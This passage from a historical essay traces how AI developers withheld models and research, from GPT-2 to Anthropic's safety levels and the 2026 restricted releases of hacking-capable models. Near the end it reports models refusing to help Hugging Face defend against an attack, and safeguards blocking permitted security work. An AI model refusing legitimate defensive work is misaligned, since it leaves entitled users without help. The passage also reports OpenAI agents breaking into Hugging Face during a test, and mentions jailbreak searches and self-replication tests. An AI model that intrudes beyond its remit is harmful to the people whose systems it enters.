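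An executive who gives in to such protests is making a business decision, because engineers are expensive to replace. But the engineers protested for moral reasons, so "corporate caution" can partly reflect the ethics of employees who threaten to resign.

### LaMDA and Galactica

Google was cautious with its early chatbots, much as it had been with face search. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but did not open it to the general public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two weeks Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether their company had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, answered that Google faced much greater reputational risk than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively.

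Neven had said almost exactly the same thing about a different technology eleven years earlier. The repetition is good evidence that Google's settled habit of caution predates any AI governance programme. Dean's remark deserves more weight than a press release because he was speaking to colleagues who wanted a faster launch.

Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, remembered the motive differently. She said ethical concerns were the most important reason for withholding LaMDA. She admitted that this could sound like public relations, but thought all the managers above her were sincerely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. She also said Google was reluctant to use the models even in its own internal products. Outsiders couldn't have misused those products, so this reluctance suggests Google also distrusted what the models would say.

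Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. A rival's launch had ended the restraint, as the corporate account predicts. In the earlier example, the app would earn $50 million against an expected loss of $100 million from a scandal. If waiting would also cost Google $80 million in users who left for ChatGPT, launching would be worth $130 million. That is more than the expected loss, so the company should launch even though a scandal is as likely as before.

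The timing is not decisive, however, because concern about misuse would have led to the same timing. Once anyone can use ChatGPT, withholding a similar chatbot protects the public much less. OpenAI had given a similar reason for publishing the larger versions of GPT-2.

With face search, by contrast, Google held back even after a competitor had gone first. IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities* summarises a New York Times report that engineers at Facebook and Google had built tools they claimed could name any face, and that neither company had released them. By 2020 a start-up called Clearview AI was selling such a service to American police. But Clearview wasn't taking away Google's users, and the lawsuits against it made the business look no safer. A rival's release seems to end a company's caution only when the rival threatens something the company needs.

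When Meta withdrew its Galactica demo, it protected its reputation but did little to prevent misuse. The model was trained on scientific papers and meant to help researchers. Meta put the demo online in November 2022 and removed it after three days, because users had quickly got it to write confident but false science. Journalists could no longer generate a bogus paper in seconds on Meta's website, but the weights were still available for download, so people could still use the model to mass-produce such papers.

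### GPT-3 behind a paid API

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June it began offering access through an API, its first commercial product. The 2018 report had recommended central access licensing partly because a provider could block abuse, but OpenAI did not start the API for that purpose.

Cameron, the senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed about GPT-2, said the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool. Colleagues had noticed that the more people tried a large model, the more they learned about it. They soon realised that outsiders might pay to use it. Cameron said Microsoft's $1 billion investment the year before had also given OpenAI "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Another employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw the API as dealing with "unfinished business from GPT-2".

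OpenAI's announcement gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights: the income would pay for research, the model was so large that only big companies could run it themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending access. Any one of these reasons might have been enough. That September OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. The deal fits the commercial motive best, though it did not give spammers access to the weights.

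The way OpenAI ran the service is better evidence of its motives than its choice of an API. OpenAI kept a waiting list for more than a year, reviewed what customers planned to build and capped the length of the text they could generate. A company interested only in income should accept customers quickly and refuse few. In its 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI said it had ended the list after growing more confident that it could detect abuse. A shortage of computing power could also explain the waiting list, but not why staff vetted the applications.

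OpenAI had expected political disinformation but instead often found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It stopped hundreds of users and found that the cap on length had little effect on violations. OpenAI could learn this only because it could see what people did with the model, so controlling access had a safety benefit, whatever the motive.

Safety measures often helped the business as well. OpenAI wrote that its rate limits, meant to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending. It said it had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, for research on long-term safety, but developers also overwhelmingly preferred it. We can't tell from such measures which motive came first. It is also harder to test OpenAI's promise to keep investing in safety at the expense of profit, because the company had rarely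 needed to choose between the two.

Part of the GPT-3 story fits none of the four business motives. Cameron said OpenAI had delayed the paper because of worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Then it deliberately published a "really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, with no blog post. The researchers were trying to avoid the kind of attention they had courted with GPT-2, though a company that wanted investors, recruits and customers had commercial reasons to seek it.

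The delay and the dull paper look like the race argument in practice. The idea could have come from several places, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had decided in 2018 to publish less so as not to speed up other laboratories. Business pressure also limited the restraint. Cameron described the fear that someone else would publish first, and said of the delay, "it's months, it doesn't really count". The researchers had wanted a quiet paper, but the people selling the API needed publicity. In July early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing computer code, and the model became one of the most publicised AI systems yet.

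Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, thought the paper itself had done the damage by showing that simply making models bigger worked. He said serious researchers had widely dismissed that idea. In Bostrom's terms this was an idea hazard, and keeping the weights on a server doesn't contain it.

OpenAI's control over GPT-3 lasted because the model was expensive. Others had matched GPT-2 within months. Leahy and other members of the volunteer group EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3, and by February 2022 they had published a model about one-ninth its size. Shevlane describes the high cost and the controlled API as two parts of a strategy against misuse, but he does not say OpenAI planned it that way. He writes that it may have been a business strategy, with the protection against misuse as a bonus.

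### From hidden weights to hidden methods

Private laboratories had never shared everything. When the digital-rights group EFF criticised the GPT-2 decision in 2019, it noted that they already had reasons to withhold data and code that might contain proprietary information. After GPT-2 they also withheld more of their models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind most often gave outsiders no access.

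Solaiman helped run the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and then moved to Hugging Face, whose business depends on shared models. She acknowledged that powerful models may need more safeguards, and listed competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding what others would need to copy a model. Her chart can't separate these reasons, because the models most useful to criminals also tend to be the most valuable to their owners.

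Developers of models like GPT-3 usually kept the weights private, and often the code too, but they nearly always described the model's design and training settings. Those details help competitors. EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for its own. A company determined to protect its trade secrets would have left them out, but researchers wanted credit for work that others could check, and laboratories were competing to hire them.

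OpenAI ended this practice with GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 omitted the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of compute, the training data and the training method, citing both competition and safety. The next day Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more capable.

Sutskever's ranking is believable because the opposite answer would have made OpenAI look better. The details OpenAI left out also support him. A fraudster can't train a copy of GPT-4 from its parameter count. Only an organisation with a lot of money and many engineers could use that information, which in practice means a competitor or a government. A fraudster would want access to GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI was selling.

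The race argument could also justify hiding the methods, and Sutskever had used it that way in his 2016 email to the other founders. By 2023 OpenAI was sharing less of its science, as he had proposed, but he now gave competition as the main reason, which he had not mentioned in that email. Bostrom's argument may have made the company more willing to accept secrecy, but the secrecy began when it did because of competition. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after spending part of that time testing it for dangerous behaviour. Competition is a poor explanation for that delay, since rivals were working on similar models. The date of GPT-4's release is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than OpenAI's silence about how it built the model.

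Google DeepMind later tightened its rules on publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade more colleagues before publishing. Some staff also described a reluctance to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. The embargo has a fixed end, like a disclosure deadline in computer security, but nobody uses the six months to write a patch. The delay gives Google time to use an idea before its competitors can. Holding back unflattering comparisons protects Google's reputation but does not prevent criminal misuse.

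### Where business motives fall short

The commercial explanation fits GPT-2 least well. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months in 2019, when it had no product to protect, and then released it. Its staff started on the tool that became the API about two months later. Commercial motives arguably better explain the change of policy in 2020, when OpenAI had something to sell and stopped releasing its weights.

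It is also hard to explain why misuse by strangers became the usual reason for withholding research. Schmidt and Neven had given that reason in 2011, but only for withholding a product. Google kept publishing its face-recognition research. In 2015 its researchers described FaceNet, a face-recognition system with record accuracy on a standard test, and within a year a team at Carnegie Mellon University had built a free version from the paper. Google was offering no face search at the time, for fear of what people might do with it, yet it had published how to build the central component. With GPT-4, OpenAI instead sold the product while keeping its methods secret.

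Companies feared scandals, lawsuits and competitors throughout those years, so these fears can't explain why researchers began to worry about releasing papers and model weights, when executives had worried only about products. Since 2015, OpenAI's founders had privately discussed withholding dangerous work. The Oxford workshop and the 2018 report, to which OpenAI's staff contributed, then made the risk of misuse a reason a laboratory could give publicly for not publishing.

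## Anthropic's safety levels and the biosafety model

In 2021 Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, a promise that lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic based the structure of this policy on the rules for handling dangerous microbes, so biology clearly influenced an AI developer, though it is harder to say which part of biology the influence came from.

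### Biosafety levels 1 to 4

American laboratories set their precautions according to four biosafety levels. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines them in a manual it publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The level depends on how infectious an organism is, how it spreads, how severe a disease it causes and what the laboratory plans to do with it.

| Level | Organisms | Example | Typical precautions |
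|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy people ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, work on open benches |
| 2 | Moderate risk, mostly through swallowing, cuts or splashes | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, cabinets for work that may splash |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease that can spread through the air | Tuberculosis | Sealed windows, filtered air, two sets of doors |
| 4 | Exotic, life-threatening disease with no treatment | Marburg virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, showers on leaving |

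The biosafety level system grew out of laboratory accidents. Surveys counted 4,079 infections and 168 deaths among laboratory workers between 1930 and 1978, and for most of the infections nobody could identify what had gone wrong. In 1974 CDC sorted pathogens into classes by hazard. Two years later NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which followed from the Asilomar meeting, set out four increasingly strict levels of physical containment. CDC and NIH published the first edition of their joint manual in 1984.

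CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself as advice, not regulation. But institutions that take NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow NIH's own guidelines, so a laboratory that ignores them can lose its funding.

### From microbes to models

Anthropic (2023) called its version AI Safety Levels and said they were "modeled loosely after" the government's biosafety levels. Each level pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model needs, including those of the levels below. Level 1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. Models at that level might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be of much use. Anthropic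 thought the next generation of models might reach level 3, and it promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

Anthropic also said the comparison fails at the upper levels. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels are for systems that nobody has built, so Anthropic had to write rules for dangers it could only guess at.

The levels apply only to catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, caused directly by a model. Fake news does not count, and GPT-2 would presumably belong at level 1 with the models of 2018. Four years after helping to release GPT-2, Amodei and Clark were running a company with written rules for more dangerous models. This makes it more believable that OpenAI was sincere in 2019 when it said it was practising for such models.

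### Level 3, step by step

Under the 2023 policy, a model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain itself without human help. Anthropic counted any ability that someone could bring out with extra training costing less than 1 per cent of the original training. A model that could explain how to make a weapon but had been trained to refuse would therefore still reach level 3, because a thief could cheaply train away the refusals.

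Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could learn from search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline so that developers could not each excuse a dangerous model by pointing to someone else's, as OpenAI had done with the larger versions of GPT-2.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and each time a model's "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase away from becoming dangerous. If the danger begins at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that passes at 99 will be tested again by 396, well short of 600. This works only if the developers have judged the sixfold margin correctly, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet put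 a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

For biology, specialists first had to work out which attacks were plausible, then which abilities would make them easier, and finally what a test could measure. The tests for self-copying were more concrete. In one, the model had to write a program that would spread to poorly protected computers. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the warning if it passed half the tasks. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would pass a given task about 65 per cent of the time, so the test errs on the side of caution.

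If a model triggered the warning, Anthropic had to pause training until it had level 3 security or had shown that the test was too cautious. Level 3 security was meant to make criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the weights, and to make theft expensive even for governments. If a model had already crossed the threshold, executives had to lock access to the weights and consider deleting them.

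Customers and staff could use a level 3 model only after experts had spent dozens of hours on each kind of danger and failed to get seriously useful help from it. Anthropic could then sell access, but publishing the weights would be difficult or impossible, because the experts would also have to fail to get such help after retraining the model themselves.

### Containment and publication

People who credit "biosecurity" with this policy could mean either the rules for containing organisms or the limits on creating them and publishing the results. Biosafety levels cover only containment. Fouchier and Kawaoka made their ferret viruses in laboratories with more than the standard level 3 precautions, and the American government still asked the journals to cut the details.

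Anthropic named only the biosafety containment scheme as its model. In the AI version, the model weights take the place of the virus, and computer security takes the place of sealed rooms. But biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents, while Anthropic's level 3 security guards against theft, which the CDC manual covers separately under biosecurity.

The rules on what customers may get from a model are closer to the H5N1 dispute, because both concern who should receive dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's policy let vetted researchers use abilities that it withheld from everyone else, an arrangement much like the abandoned plan for sharing the flu papers' details.

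The promise to pause training resembles biology's later controls on funding, but the policy never mentions those controls, so Anthropic may have reached the idea independently. Other parts of the policy come from computer security. Anthropic promised a private channel for reporting weaknesses in its models, quick repairs, and a process for sharing the reports with other laboratories.

### Who shaped the policy

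Anthropic wrote its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals was its team for testing dangerous abilities, and became the independent group METR at the end of 2023. In a statement for the British government's AI summit in autumn 2023, Anthropic said the Alignment Research Center had first suggested policies of this kind. Anthropic credits AI safety researchers with the idea of tying safeguards to tested abilities, and says it took the numbered levels from biology.

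The policy does not mention FHI, but the two are connected through several people. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide about training and release. Its lead author was Toby Shevlane, by then at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors included Allan Dafoe, Sebastian Farquhar and other former FHI researchers. Christiano, whom Anthropic credits, and Clark, one of its founders, were also co-authors, so both had worked on the central idea with people from FHI four months before Anthropic adopted it. Joint authorship doesn't show who persuaded whom, and Christiano may have brought the idea to the others.

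Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former FHI staff member, is a weaker link between FHI and Anthropic's policy. RAND researchers advised Anthropic on protecting its model weights, and Matheny and Christiano were among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board had to consult before changing the policy. Matheny could have influenced the policy from either position, but no published record shows that he did.

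The links to biosecurity specialists are more direct. Anthropic thanked none of them by name in 2023, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) named Deloitte and SecureBio among the company's advisers on biological threats. Deloitte had bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had tested Anthropic's early models and carried out the American government's study of gain-of-function research during the funding pause. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who co-founded SecureBio, has long argued that some knowledge about pathogens is too dangerous to spread.

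Anthropic took its safety levels from specialists in containing microbes. Some of its advice on what the levels should guard against came from people who had spent years debating dangerous research. Neither influence depended on FHI.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By then it had rewritten the biological threshold, which a model would cross if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make, obtain or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In one of its small trials, people drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable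 model, under level 2 safeguards.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added separate language models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only content related to biological weapons. They focus on long conversations that could guide someone through a whole project, since anyone can look up a single fact such as a chemical formula. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to approve some sensitive actions and limited how fast data could leave its network, which would slow the theft of such a large file.

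Anthropic began selling Opus 4 the day it announced the model, though the level 3 decision limited what customers could ask about biology. Anthropic already kept the model's weights private for commercial reasons, so the added burden was some computing power, some wrongly blocked requests and the work of building the filters.

Critics thought Anthropic was also loosening its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force at the launch, had taken effect only eight days earlier. An Effective Altruism Forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The critics had a point about level 4, which Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define before training any level 3 model. In February 2026 the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

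OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets similar thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. Both levels require strong safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, again as a precaution, and released it with added safeguards.

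### What the uplift trials found

Both companies' thresholds depend on "uplift", the difference a model makes to what someone can do. The obvious way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare the results.

OpenAI published an early study of this kind in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave them written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is far behind current models and participants only had to write answers.

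A larger trial, published in February 2026, put 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with access to AI models (about 5 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people with only the internet (about 7 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group, but this difference could also have been chance.

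The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The trial was large enough to rule out a model that turned most novices into competent virologists, but too small to rule out one that doubled the low completion rate. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, and this one had about 77.

The results probably differ from those of Anthropic's own trial because the tasks were different. A model can improve a written plan immediately, while someone handling cells for the first time also needs practice. If so, written tests will tend to overstate the danger from novices. They are less informative about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may lack only the plan.

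Anthropic (2026) supported the laboratory trial and called its results ambiguous. By then the company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't prove the risk was high either. By the time a laboratory trial produced results, developers had released stronger models.

### The end of the pledge to pause

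This ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy on 24 February 2026. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Under the new version, Anthropic would now pause on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting together. Instead, it was unsure whether its models had crossed, which weakened its case for joint action. It said policy in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone, citing RAND's view that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to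 meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix. It also adds public safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding, and risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review.

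Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text is much narrower, and would not have covered ordinary competition from OpenAI or Google. Its example of a reason for substantially loosening the rules is an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe.

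METR had helped Anthropic design the original policy. Its policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that the change was understandable but showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models. He welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that would cause alarm.

Anthropic's best defence is the race argument, that a laboratory should wait only if it is ahead. But every company can claim that it is not far enough ahead. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and both companies had now reserved the right not to pause in that situation.

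Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that a company could follow while still selling its models. These included its filters and security measures, and it said the level 3 safeguards had come at a reasonable cost. OpenAI adopted a similar framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. Anthropic credits its own example, though the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Laws have since made part of the practice compulsory. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the governance group that began inside FHI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws put the same burden on competitors by making developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but they do not restore Anthropic's old promise to stop.

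Biology's containment levels have lasted longer partly because laboratories competing for the same federal grants have to follow the same rules. Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models against them and could change them by a vote of its board. CDC and NIH have issued six editions of their biosafety manual since 1984, while the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years.

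## Restricted release of models with hacking ability in 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day its weaker pause policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits for them without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get it. OpenAI restricted the hacking functions of its own model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Later that month it shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was unhappy with how the model itself behaved.

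### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says the newcomers include power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

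Anthropic argued that the skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, and that other developers would soon have equally capable models. It wanted to give defenders a head start. As the programmer Willison (2026) summarized the argument, the whole software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, describes the terms of access. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored automatically for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic planned to block many such requests in any model it sold to the public.

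Anthropic had modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on biology's containment levels, but it wrote in a footnote that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

Anthropic also promised to report the flaws to the people who maintain the software, reveal the details once a fix was in place, and publish within 90 days an account of what it had learned. In the meantime it published cryptographic hashes of many findings. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and attackers learn almost nothing from it because they can't practically work backwards to the text. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company had that finding on the earlier date.

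Patching flaws took longer than finding them. By 22 May, according to the initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that presumably excludes flaws not yet patched.

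By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, but outside security firms had only had time to review 6,376 of them.

The security company VulnCheck complained in June that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without any details appearing. It also thought the disclosure policy contradicted itself. In one passage, Anthropic says it aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. In another, it says it generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two passages are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a summary first and the instructions for an attack later. That wouldn't explain the ten overdue findings, though the policy lets Anthropic extend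 a deadline for security reasons.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had this ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

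Astra scored perfectly on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI then had to begin disclosing to the browser's maintainers.

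OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. A small group of testers received the full functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests that used tricks to get around the safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account monitoring were meant to catch some of the rest.

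Such safeguards also obstruct honest users and can leave defenders with a second-choice tool in an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

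At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not limit who can buy the model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was selling a cheaper model, also at the Critical level, to all its paying users, with the protections it had built for Astra.

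In November OpenAI released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a test system in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default limits so much that the new models were less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. A company thinking only of sales would have little reason to do this, unless it feared a scandal if a customer were hacked.

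### How closely the two releases follow disclosure

The companies withheld both the details of particular flaws and the models that could find more. Withholding the details was ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but the comparison is less straightforward for the models.

| Step in disclosure | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn whoever can fix the weakness | Nobody could fix it | Major software makers received the model | Testers received the full functions; maintainers heard of the flaws OpenAI found |
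| Give them time | Nine months, with nothing to patch | About two months before a related public model | Almost none before the public release |
| Fix the weakness | No patch possible | Many patches, and a long queue | Patches for particular flaws |
| Publish after a fix or a deadline | Full weights | Details of flaws, but not the weights | Details of flaws, but not the weights |

The analogy that failed for GPT-2 mostly works here, because Apple, Google and Microsoft can patch the systems that Mythos Preview attacks.

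Mythos Preview fits better than Astra because Anthropic gave defenders time. In June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public form, blocked risky work in security and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners without those blocks. The first partners therefore had at least two months when Anthropic offered the public nothing comparable. OpenAI gave its testers a more powerful version of Astra than the public got, but at almost the same time.

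Neither case has a proper equivalent of the patch that ends secrecy in vulnerability disclosure. Mythos Preview can look for another flaw in a program after a programmer fixes the first, so patches don't make the model itself harmless. Anthropic therefore said it would release models of this class once it had safeguards strong enough to block misuse. Meeting that condition depends on Anthropic's work on its own product, so the release would not come sooner even if the partners finished every repair.

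The model had no release deadline either, and no outsider could enforce one. Competition was the closest thing to a deadline. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would soon spread, and OpenAI announced a comparable model less than five months later.

### Whether the companies borrowed the custom

Both companies say plainly that they drew on existing disclosure practice in handling the flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adopts the "industry standard 90-day disclosure deadline". It allows 14 more days if a vendor is close to a fix, as Google's Project Zero does, and shortens the deadline to seven days for critical flaws already under attack. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 30 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator.

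Anthropic last updated this policy on 6 March 2026, ten days after its staff began using Mythos and a month before the public heard of it. The company therefore did not adopt the custom in response to criticism of its April decision, though it may well have revised the policy with Mythos in mind. Anthropic's undated proposal *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also applies the idea to AI itself, citing coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity as a precedent for developers who discover dangers in their models and need to tell one another.

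OpenAI's commitment is older but looser. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) appeared almost fifteen months before the company declared Astra Critical, so Astra can't have been the pretext for it. The policy still has OpenAI report flaws privately to the vendor, but it leaves the timing of disclosure "open-ended by default", partly because OpenAI expected its models to find complicated flaws that would take longer to fix. Microsoft took much the same position in 2010. This gives overworked maintainers more time, but it puts less pressure than Anthropic's policy on vendors that want to ignore a flaw.

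Neither company gives the disclosure custom as its reason for restricting its model. Anthropic refers to the "dual-use nature" of the model's abilities, a phrase that biologists and security specialists both use, and OpenAI refers to its own framework. But Anthropic wanted software makers to repair their products before attackers had the same tool, and the disclosure custom has the same purpose. Anthropic also announced the restriction and its handling of the flaws together, so the people who planned one were very likely thinking of the other.

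Anthropic's use of security professionals is weaker evidence that its restraint came from vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic promises that a human security researcher will generally review each report, and it engaged six outside security firms to check its findings. These people would know disclosure customs from their work, but any company reporting thousands of flaws would need to hire them anyway. Neither launch announcement identifies who first proposed keeping the model from the public.

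A security engineer could have designed all of these steps without any help from FHI.

### Sales and standing with governments

Restricting access to a model can also benefit a company commercially. After using up free credits, Anthropic's partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (the chunks of text a model handles) that they sent to Mythos Preview, and $125 for every million it produced. Infobae reports prices for GPT-6.2 Astra that it says are 20 per cent lower than before, which implies that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, so Mythos Preview was two and a half times as expensive. The warning about Mythos Preview also served as advertising, as it had with GPT-2, and the model's first users included some of the richest companies in the world.

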